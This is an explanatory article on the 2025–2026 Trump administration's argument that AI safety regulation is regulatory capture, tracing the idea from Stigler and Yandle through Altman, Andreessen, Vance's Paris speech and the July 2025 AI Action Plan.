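# The Trump administration's charge that AI safety regulation is regulatory capture, 2025–2026

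## What is regulatory capture, and who applied the charge to AI before 2025?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain, or its leading firms. Economists used the idea in the twentieth century to explain why truckers, airlines and licensed professions so often defended the rules that bound them. During Donald Trump's second term as US president, which began in January 2025, his officials and advisers applied it to artificial intelligence. They argued that calls for AI safety regulation, which would require developers to guard against serious harm from advanced AI systems, serve large AI companies by shutting out smaller competitors.

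The capture charge was often made alongside the argument that rules on AI safety, bias or misinformation are a way to impose left-wing political views through AI systems (the ideological-control argument). Trump's officials inherited both. The capture charge came from free-market economics and reached them through Silicon Valley investors. The ideological-control argument grew out of a decade of disputes over what social media companies should take down.

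### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which treats regulation as a good with supply and demand. Industries want it because the state can give them benefits they cannot secure on their own, namely subsidies, barriers to new firms, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. Politicians provide it because small groups with a lot at stake organise, and the public mostly does not. Suppose a rule costs each of a hundred million households one dollar and gives all the money to ten firms. Each firm gains ten million dollars, so it has far more reason to lobby for the rule than any household has to lobby against it. Stigler looked for this pattern in state weight limits on trucks and in occupational licensing.

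Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. In the opening passage, which Marginal Revolution reprinted as its *Quote of the Day* (2018), he allowed that an industry may also have regulation "thrust upon it".

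Even admirers of the paper think its thesis is too strong. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's five core weaknesses, with that sentence as the main example. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory in the 1970s, concluded that no single interest gets everything it wants, because officials who answer to voters have to balance the demands on them.

Capture can also happen gradually. Legislators pass a rule to restrain an industry, and over the years the firms bend it until it protects them from newcomers. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes this version and cautions that none of this proves regulation is bad, a point people tend to omit when they apply the idea to AI. The lesson is that people should not presume a rule is good, but should count its costs and benefits and identify who pays and who gains.

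### Three situations under one name

People who say "regulatory capture" about AI may have any of three situations in mind, and each needs different evidence.

In one sense, regulatory capture means that an industry has won over its regulator. Officials depend on the firms for information, expect to work for them later, or come to share their views. To show this, a critic has to point to an agency and its decisions. The United States had no AI regulator in 2023, and as of October 2026, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Congress had still not passed a law broadly regulating the technology. So a critic who talks of a captured federal AI regulator is predicting how an agency that does not exist would behave.

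A firm may also seek a rule because it will hurt rivals more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. This doesn't require officials to be corrupt or even friendly. The economist Bruce Yandle, in his 1999 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, gives as his best example the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. They required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, costly equipment for cleaning exhaust, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated, because cleaner western coal lost its advantage. Yandle also cites the timber company Weyerhaeuser. Protection for the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres of the company's land, but it also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit in 1992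 rose 81 per cent, to $86.6 million.

The evidence here is in the text of the rule. The signs Yandle lists are stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing plants, and requirements to use a particular technology when a performance target would have been enough.

A sincere campaigner's cause can also happen to help a firm. Yandle described this pairing in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. He had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and he was surprised to find some industry representatives afraid that he would succeed in getting costly rules removed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he explained what he had seen through the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays.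 Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds, which supplied a respectable public argument. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they profited when their legal competitors closed for the day.

In the 1999 essay, Yandle described his theory as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman that explains how public-interest arguments can end up serving private interests. Moral appeals and campaign money each fail alone, he argued, but succeed together. He did not suggest that the Baptists were frauds or wrong about drink. He observed that bootleggers care more about the details of a law than its principle, so they would back a ban on Sunday sales but oppose a ban on Sunday drinking.

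A safety campaigner's sincerity is therefore weak evidence about who gains from a rule, and a company's gain is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. A necessary rule can still be profitable for somebody. Both sides overlooked this in much of the later argument over AI, as one proved that a company would benefit and the other proved that its founders were sincere.

### Altman's licences

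The idea reached AI policy in the spring of 2023, about six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do. Altman said he would first "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency would enforce safety standards and could take licences away. Altman also wanted global standards. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and argued that American power over the supply of AI chips gave Washington the leverage to set them, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

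Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he could not recall large companies coming to the committee to "plead with us to regulate them", and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Christina Montgomery of IBM replied that her company had for years asked for what it called precision regulation, which would apply where the technology meets society.

The third witness, the New York University professor Gary Marcus, went further than either company and proposed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. He thought the companies might accept global rules because none of them would want to train a separate expensive model for each of 190 countries, or for Missouri and California. Trump's officials later made a similar argument for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, but without the new regulator Marcus wanted.

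Altman's proposal is the closest thing in this history to the textbook case. A licence controls entry to a market, which is one of the things Stigler expected industries to want from the state, and Altman ran the best-known firm in the market. But he proposed licensing only above a threshold of capability, which only a few very rich companies were near, and he told the senators that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Marcus, who had no AI company to protect, also wanted a regulator. Whether the licence protected incumbents would have depended on where the agency set the threshold and whether it later moved, and Altman described the threshold only as "a certain scale".

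### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Three weeks later Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, answered with a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, dates it to 6 June. In the manifesto, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the public fear of AI a moral panic and used Yandle's distinction to identify who was feeding it. The Baptists, he wrote, truly believed that AI might destroy humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation made them part of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and from open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change.

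In Yandle's theory, both the bootleggers and the Baptists get something, since the bars do close on Sunday. Andreessen changed it so that the bootleggers win and the Baptists end up as dupes. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to rein in banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the same banks then grew much larger. This is a real objection to well-intentioned safety laws, although the banks' growth does not by itself show that the act caused it.

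Andreessen's other change is harder to defend. He counted many of the apparent Baptists as bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them. By that standard, neither people who study AI risk for a living nor venture capitalists who write about it can be disinterested. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links offered as proof and found researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported both benefits and dangers.

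Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives was not enough, and he went on to dispute the risks themselves. His remedy for capture was to let big AI companies and start-ups alike build as fast as they could, with the government protecting neither. He did not want to restrain the incumbents, the companies that already hold strong positions in a market, except by denying them the state's help.

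Others made the same charge. Bill Gurley, another venture investor, gave a talk on regulatory capture in September 2023 at the conference of *All-In*, a podcast whose hosts include David Sacks, later Trump's chief adviser on AI. In October Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two other leading AI developers, of trying to capture the industry's regulation. LeCun is not an ally of Trump, so the charge was not confined to the right. Meta had its own stake, since it was giving its models away for others to download, which a licensing regime might have stopped.

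### The Little Tech agenda

On 5 July 2024 Andreessen's firm turned the argument into a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called start-ups "Little Tech", in contrast to Big Tech incumbents. They wrote that successful companies begin as start-ups and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking regulatory capture, which they defined as a wall of laws and regulations that new firms cannot scale. They said the firm would support politicians who backed Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it and work in good faith with those in between, whatever their party or their views on other subjects.

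Little of the document is about AI. The two founders complained that regulators had investigated and threatened blockchain companies, and that agencies were getting clearance to do the same to AI, but they named no AI rule and no company that had asked for one. They also objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains and to the blocking of deals in which big companies buy start-ups. The last complaint fits poorly with the others. What is good for investors in start-ups is often good for competition, but when an incumbent buys a young rival, the rival's investors get paid and the market loses a competitor.

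Dave Karpf's *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had put nearly $50 million into political action committees since December 2023. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign vehicle, which spent $10 million against Democratic congresswoman Katie Porter. The firm's self-interest does not make the agenda's argument false, but it does mean that the firm's own test applies to it. Yandle had already remarked that loosening a rule, like imposing one, helps some people and burdens others. A campaign against AI rules can have its Baptists, who care about open research and free speech, and its bootleggers, who own shares. On 16 July, the firm's two founders discussed the agenda in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), and said that they would support Trump.

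### Where the ideological-control argument came from

An early form of this argument also appears in Andreessen's 2023 essay, but in a different chapter and against different people. Gordon (2023) used its slogan in the headline *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. Andreessen reasoned from the history of social media. He granted that every platform has to restrict some content, but argued that once a system for restricting it exists, governments and activists will press for more. He said the demands for action on "hate speech" and "misinformation" were now moving from social media to AI. Because he expected AI to become the "control layer for everything", he thought the fight over AI would matter far more than the one over social media.

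He conflated campaigners and academics who wanted to shape what AI systems produce with his bootleggers, the executives who wanted to limit who could build AI. Jacobs objected in his notes that Andreessen had also conflated people who fear human extinction with people who want speech codes, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of those who fear extinction, was hardly "woke". Both conflations reappeared in Washington.

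The best-known example came eight months later, in February 2024, when users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that requests for pictures of historical figures returned Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and American founding fathers who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were unacceptable. Conservatives took this as proof that a handful of engineers could write their politics into a product used by millions. They had a point about the engineers, but the episode is weak evidence about regulation, because no law had required Google to do any of this.

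The link to government came through Executive Order 14110, which Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, signed on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make demands of industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department, describe how it protected the model from theft and report the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The order did not require companies to get a licence or any other permission to release a model. It also told agencies to write guidance on testing and on labelling AI-generated content, and to keep landlords, benefits offices and federal contractors from using AI in ways that worsened discrimination.

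Judged by Yandle's list of signs, the reporting duty looks poorly suited to capture. It applied to the largest developers and not to start-ups, since no model then known had reached the general threshold. Critics could reply that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would eventually cover smaller firms. The text gave more support to the ideological-control argument. Biden's definition of safety testing included the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so tests for bias came under the same heading as tests for dangerous capabilities.

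In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". They promised to support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing instead. That summer, a politician could still object to left-wing ideas in AI regulation without also arguing that it favored incumbents, or the reverse. The platform does not mention incumbents or small competitors, and the Little Tech agenda, published the same month, does not mention left-wing ideas. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

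### The officials and advisers

The people who joined the two arguments came mostly from venture capital or had worked close to it.

| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Senator for Ohio, then Vice President | Senator January 2023 to January 2025; Vice President since 20 January 2025 |
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto "czar"; co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Trump's choice for both in December 2024; left as czar 26 March 2026; still co-chair as of October 2026 |
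| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; co-chair of the same council | Director since March 2025 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Trump's choice in December 2024; departure set for the end of June 2026 |
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence; second AI czar | Trump's choice as czar 4 October 2026 |

Vance was already making the capture charge as a senator. He had worked in venture capital, at one point for a firm of the investor Peter Thiel, who later financed his Senate campaign. Sacks is a former PayPal executive who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. Kratsios, another Thiel associate, was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*,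 credits him with shaping the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and reports that he left to start an outside institution for AI policy.

Accounts of Sacks's position differ, mainly because he held two titles. He was a special government employee, which allowed him to work 130 days in any twelve months, and he told Bloomberg on 26 March 2026 that he had reached the end of his time (*White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, The Straits Times). An administration official confirmed the same day to Mitchell (2026), for *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, that he was no longer czar. The White House had announced the members of the President’s Council on Science and Technology one day earlier, and some reports of that announcement still called him czar. Two weeks later, Zeitzer (2026), in *White House Announces New Members of President’s Council on Science and Technology*,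 listed him as "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", probably because the January 2025 order that re-established the council gives that office a co-chair's seat.

Sacks seems to have run AI policy inside the White House until 26 March 2026 and to have advised from outside it since. So he made his 2025 remarks about Anthropic as the president's AI czar, and his remarks in the September 2026 dispute over slowing AI down as an outside adviser. Andreessen also has an official role. Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists him among the council's first thirteen members, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

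### The tech right and the populist right

Most of these advisers belong to the tech right, the investors and founders, many from Silicon Valley, who back Trump and favour light regulation of technology. The populist right is older and much larger, and claims to speak for ordinary people against elites. It includes both Trump's administration and critics of it, such as his former strategist Steve Bannon. Both groups dislike Big Tech and content moderation, which is why the capture charge and the ideological-control argument appealed to them. But investors on the tech right want fewer rules for new companies, while many populists want more rules for powerful ones, including the companies those investors own. The groups also disagree about immigration. Andreessen and Horowitz had asked in their agenda for more high-skilled immigrants, and when Trump picked Krishnan in December 2024, activists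 on the populist right attacked the choice over that issue. Vance had ties to both groups, through his career in venture capital and a Senate campaign run on populist themes.

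## What did Vance argue in Paris in February 2025?

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international AI meetings that began in Britain in 2023. He told political leaders and technology executives that restricting AI would help the companies that already dominated the industry. In the same part of the speech, he accused governments, businesses and non-profit organisations of pushing social agendas through AI. He had made both complaints as a senator.

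### Vance's record as a senator

Vance came to politics from venture capital with a strong dislike of the largest technology companies. According to Roll Call's *Once a tech investor, Vance is now Big Tech critic* (2024), he filed a brief in 2021 in an Ohio lawsuit that sought to make Google a public utility, and he later called for the company's break-up. In February 2024 he told an antitrust conference that Lina Khan, Biden's Federal Trade Commission chair, was doing a "pretty good job". Other Republicans often attacked Khan for her antitrust cases, and Washington Examiner's *Vance says FTC’s Lina Khan doing ‘pretty good job’* described his remarks as a break with his party.

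Sexton (2024) suggested in *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that this hostility might be principled or self-serving. Start-up investors make money when incumbents lose ground, and Andreessen had invested in Narya Capital, the firm Vance co-founded. But so had Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, so Vance's investors do not all have the same interests.

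Vance objected to Google's politics as much as its size. In March 2024 he called it "one of the most dangerous companies in the world" and accused it of forcing left-wing bias on Americans. That June he and two other Republican senators wrote to Google about Gemini's images and other answers. They asked how Google had developed the model and what it was doing to keep political bias out, according to *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), from Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office.

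He also supported open-source AI, which he thought could stop "crazy people" from using the technology to fuel "left-wing bias", according to Clark's *A Venture Capitalist Heads to the White House*. Open-source AI is the most coherent link between his two complaints. If anyone can run and alter a model, no single company decides what AI tells people. Anything that protects a few large developers from competition therefore also makes their biases matter more.

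Vance made the capture charge at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as running mate. He granted that AI raised real dangers, such as chatbots that would help predators reach children. But he worried, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-732*, that this "legitimate concern" was being used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". He said chief executives of large technology companies kept coming to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation, and that a law Congress passed under that pressure would help them and not the consumer.

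The witness he was questioning, Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group for small software companies, agreed completely. Reed later told another senator that if a federal agency licensed large language models, the winners would "just happen" to be companies worth trillions of dollars. In its written testimony, however, the association denied that a handful of firms dominated the market, criticised an inquiry by Khan's agency into AI investments, and opposed stopping Amazon, Microsoft and Google from building models on their own cloud services. Vance and Reed agreed that regulation would entrench the incumbents but disagreed about whether the incumbents were a problem.

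Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told the committee that Google, Meta and Amazon could comply with far more rigorous rules than small businesses could, and that the law should have tiers. If Congress can write rules that way, the danger Vance described depends on how it drafts them.

Other senators on the committee made similar arguments. Minutes after Vance finished, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri accused the Biden administration and Big Tech of an "unholy alliance" to crowd out competitors, and then accused the administration of using AI rules to silence its political opponents. The second charge referred to an effort by the Federal Communications Commission to regulate AI in political advertising. In *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, a statement the committee published later that month, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blamed "wealthy and well-connected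 AI entrepreneurs" for exaggerating the dangers of AI.

### Order 14179

Trump signed his first AI order of the new term, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on 23 January, three days after revoking Biden's AI order. Its opening paragraph calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not define either phrase or discuss incumbents, small competitors or regulatory capture.

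It also leaves unclear how much the phrases were meant to matter. The section that sets policy doesn't mention bias. It commits the United States to "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy, so on paper they were to judge those actions against the goal of dominance. Three officials, including Sacks as adviser for AI and crypto, had 180 days to write an action plan.

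### The speech, step by step

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. Within a minute of saying this, he made the capture charge, arguing that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in this space" and would also paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). These separate harms are hard to reconcile, since nobody gains much from leading a paralysed industry. He probably meant that such rules would slow everybody but slow newcomers more.

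He then listed four points, treating regulation and ideological bias as separate subjects. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and out of the hands of authoritarian censors, and that it should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

Vance promised that the administration would not "snuff out the startups and the grad students", and that its laws would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". Andreessen and Horowitz had introduced the label "little tech" seven months earlier. Vance did not say whether "level" meant the same rule for every developer or, as in Calo's tiers, less favorable treatment for large firms. If complying with a single rule costs a firm of twenty people nearly as much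 as a firm of twenty thousand, the rule hurts the small firm more, as those who make the capture charge predict. Calo's tiers would avoid that.

His examples were European. He said foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies operating abroad, and that America would not accept it. He objected that the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, made companies take down posts and police "so-called misinformation". He accepted protecting children from online predators, but thought it quite different to keep adults from opinions a government disliked. He also said the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, left smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, so some blocked European users. Some research on the law supports that complaint.

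Only the privacy law fits the capture charge. The Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it burdens the incumbents most. Vance used it as an example of censorship, which serves his argument well enough, but it is a poor example of a rule that protects Big Tech.

In a passage on power stations and chip factories, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He then argued that overregulation would prevent a new industrial revolution, and so would letting AI fall into the hands of "massive players" that wanted to use it to censor people or control their thoughts. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had "an incumbent advantage in the market". When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, governments should ask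 whether the rules would benefit the people or the incumbent.

In the next sentence, Vance said that governments, businesses and non-profit organisations had advanced "downright ahistorical social agendas through AI". As evidence, he cited image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, a reference to the Gemini episode. He said the administration would therefore ensure that American AI systems were free from ideological bias. A few sentences later, he spoke of foreign adversaries that used AI to rewrite history and censor speech.

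The word "massive" links the two claims in this passage. Vance used it to describe both the players he said want to control what people think and the incumbent he said wants safety rules. A listener naturally assumes that they are the same company, and that it wants the rules in order to win the power to control thought. Vance never said so, and he gave no example of a company that had done both things. Google made the images, and the best-known request for a licence came from Altman.

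He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands" and a tool for liberty in the right ones. He acknowledged that AI too "could be conceived of as dangerous" and said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". The comparison suits his argument because it places the danger in who holds the technology. It leaves out what worries AI safety researchers most, which is that an AI system, unlike a sword, might do something nobody using it intended.

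### Does the reasoning hold up?

Vance's question is fair, and Altman had given people reason to ask it by requesting a licensing agency. But answering it requires reading the text of a rule to see whom it covers, what compliance costs and whether small developers are exempt.

Vance named no company and no AI safety rule. He did not mention the obvious candidate, the EU's AI Act, which was the first comprehensive AI law and had taken effect the previous August in the region he was criticising. He also asked whether a safety regulation benefits the people or the incumbent, but a rule can benefit both. Protecting the spotted owl, for example, helped both the owl and the timber company Weyerhaeuser.

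Vance's claim about who was asking for regulation was also getting out of date. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported that Altman, who was at the summit, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe, while Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called the meeting a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to give more attention to AI's risks. By the logic of Vance's speech, legislators should have been asking who would benefit from the lighter rules Altman favored.

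Vance had asked that kind of question himself in May 2023, when he was a senator. He wrote to Biden's commerce secretary and trade representative to criticise technology companies for trying to "enshrine favorable policy in international agreements". The companies wanted trade provisions on the free flow of data across borders, and opponents feared that these would help them escape future regulation in the United States and elsewhere. Vance saw then that large companies also lobby against rules, but in Paris he warned other governments against imposing rules on the same kind of company.

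Vance also did not mention his own remedy, antitrust enforcement, in Paris. In the administration's first week he had said that Big Tech had "too much power", and Axios' *Vance allies set to flex antitrust muscle against Big Tech* (2025) reported in April that his allies and former aides would have a key role in pushing to break up large corporations. Antitrust enforcement directly addresses the fear of "massive players" without requiring the government to judge what an AI system says.

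### The declaration and the reaction

The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 governments, including China's, endorsed. The signatories pledged to keep AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and to protect, among other things, human rights, gender equality and intellectual property. Washington did not immediately explain its refusal, according to Deccan Herald, so any link to Vance's speech is an inference. Britain also declined to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

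The declaration was not a strong safety measure either. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described the extreme disappointment of civil society groups that had welcomed the British summit in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. The Trump administration, which had little interest in discussing safety, also opposed the declaration.

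Free-market groups welcomed the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day, called it a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. The institute quoted the line about incumbents but made little of it. It mainly argued that hobbling American companies would leave the market to autocratic states, and it wanted Europe to stop trying to "punish American AI market leaders". Since market leaders are incumbents, at least one of Vance's admirers took the speech partly as a defence of the companies he had warned about.

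The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, also approved. In an article for the Chamber on 3 March, Richards (2025) praised Vance for moving the subject from safety to opportunity and for wanting fewer barriers for developers of all sizes. He then applied Vance's criticism of Europe to American states, writing that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering "EU-style" laws and that Congress should set a single national strategy instead. He did not repeat Vance's warning about incumbents who ask for rules.

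John Mullins, in London Business School's *Deconstructing JD Vance's speech on AI* (2025), thought the speech left out foreign competition. Vance had boasted that the United States had every component of the AI industry, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken that confidence with a cheap and capable model.

Libertarians who agreed with Vance about safety rules also criticized the speech. The Cato Institute said he was right to attack overregulation but objected to his statement that the administration would "ensure" AI was free from ideological bias, because somebody in government would have to decide what counted as bias. The institute argued that every model has some bias, since even a refusal to repeat racial stereotypes is an ideological choice, if a widely accepted one. It said users are better served by a choice of competing models than by an official standard of neutrality.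 Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, found the same passage muddled because Vance complained about the images of George Washington and then declared free speech paramount.

The objection is strong because it uses Vance's own reasoning. He feared that a few powerful actors would use AI to control what people think, but his promise would give the federal government a say in what AI systems tell the public. Cato saw only two ways to keep that promise, through explicit rules on AI content or a pressure campaign on Silicon Valley.

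## What did the July 2025 AI Action Plan make of the argument?

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump's advisers had prepared under Order 14179 after collecting about 10,000 public responses. It contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, diplomacy and security. Most of them changed nothing until an agency acted on them, because the plan is not a law. On the same day Trump gave a speech and signed three executive orders, one of them aimed at "woke AI", the administration's term for AI systems it considers shaped by left-wing ideas, especially on race and sex.

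Vance had made both the capture charge and the ideological-control argument in Paris. In July the administration turned the ideological-control argument into instructions to federal agencies. The plan includes the capture charge only as a quotation, although Trump gave a bolder version of it in his speech.

### One sentence from Paris

In the plan's introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, quoted Vance's line that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. They gave this as the reason Trump revoked Biden's AI policies on his first day.

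The plan contains nothing more about the capture charge. The word "incumbent" occurs only once more, in a passage about retraining "incumbent workers". The three officials did not accuse any company of seeking rules to shut out rivals, or name any rule that had shut them out. In the plan's detailed discussion of Biden's order, they complained that it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is an objection to the burden of regulation, not to who gains from it.

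Later accounts overstate the case when they describe the plan as an attack on regulatory capture. The plan calls for fewer rules, which is also the conclusion people draw from the capture charge, but its main reasons are the need to beat China and the damage done by red tape.

### The provisions on regulation

The plan recommended that Kratsios's office ask businesses and the public which existing federal regulations hinder AI. It also recommended that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) work with every agency to revise or repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hinders AI development or use, including guidance documents and agreements between agencies.

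The plan was more cautious about the states. Weeks earlier, Congress had left a block on state AI laws out of Trump's large budget bill (Washington Examiner, *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*, 2025). The plan offers a weaker substitute. Under the plan, Washington should not let federal AI money go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations that waste the money, but it should also not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The plan does not define "burdensome" or "prudent".

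The plan's recommendation is narrower than the slogan before it. It asks agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit the money if the state's rules may make that particular funding less effective. On a strict reading, a state law on children's chatbots would not justify withholding a grant for detecting crop disease.

The plan also asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. In an interview a week after the launch, Kratsios called the funding and FCC provisions "pretty niche" and said that the real solution required Congress (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). Trump issued a separate order on state AI rules in December.

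The recommendation on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the hardest to reconcile with Vance's fear of "massive players". The plan recommends reviewing every investigation the agency opened under Biden to make sure that none advances a legal theory that unduly burdens AI innovation. It also recommends reviewing the FTC's past orders and settlements and, where appropriate, trying to change or cancel any that unduly burden it. This relief is not limited to small firms, and several of the agency's best-known orders bind very large companies, including Meta.

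In the same interview, Kratsios made an argument about company size that the plan lacks. A start-up facing one law in California and another in Colorado would struggle to comply with both, he said, while a company worth trillions of dollars probably has "enough lawyers to figure it out". His claim is about the laws' effects, so if the costs are as he described, it would be true even if no large company had ever lobbied for a state law. Instead of a general AI law, he wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with the Food and Drug Administration dealing with AI in medical diagnosis and transport officials with self-driving cars.

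### Start-ups and open models

The plan's best case for small companies concerns open-source and open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, and has little to do with regulation. The plan argues that start-ups can use these models without depending on a company that keeps its own model closed. Businesses and public bodies can run them without sending confidential data away, and academics can do experiments that need access to a model's internal workings. The plan also aims to make American open models the standard abroad, for strategic reasons.

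The AI Action Plan left the decision to release a model to its developer. It proposed a "supportive environment", including meetings to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, and better access to computing power. According to the plan, companies that want large-scale computing often have to sign long contracts with one of the giant cloud providers, which many start-ups and most academics cannot afford. The plan's remedy was a financial market in computing, with short-term and forward contracts like those for commodities.

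The Action Plan does identify an obstacle to start-ups: the price of computing power and the terms on which a few large companies sell it. Safety laws did not create that obstacle, and repealing them would not remove it. The plan does not recommend the remedy Vance had favoured as a senator, antitrust enforcement against the cloud providers.

### What Trump and Sacks said at the launch

Trump announced the plan at a Washington event that the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, had helped organise. According to Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he said that Biden's administration had been eager to regulate AI so that it could "limit this technology to just a few large companies", which would allow the administration to "centralize it, censor it, control it, weaponize it".

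Vance had suspected the incumbents, but Trump blamed the government, and he stated outright the link between market power and censorship that Vance had only implied. In Trump's version, the government schemed to keep the number of companies small so that they would be easier to control. This would reverse ordinary regulatory capture, since in Stigler's theory an industry gets regulation for its own benefit.

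Trump offered no evidence for the motive, beyond saying that "we caught them in the act" without explaining what they were caught doing. The nearest thing to support is Andreessen's claim, in interviews after the 2024 election, that Biden officials had advised him not to fund AI start-ups because they intended the technology to belong to two or three large companies working closely with the government. That is one investor's account of private meetings, and the order Biden signed required no licence.

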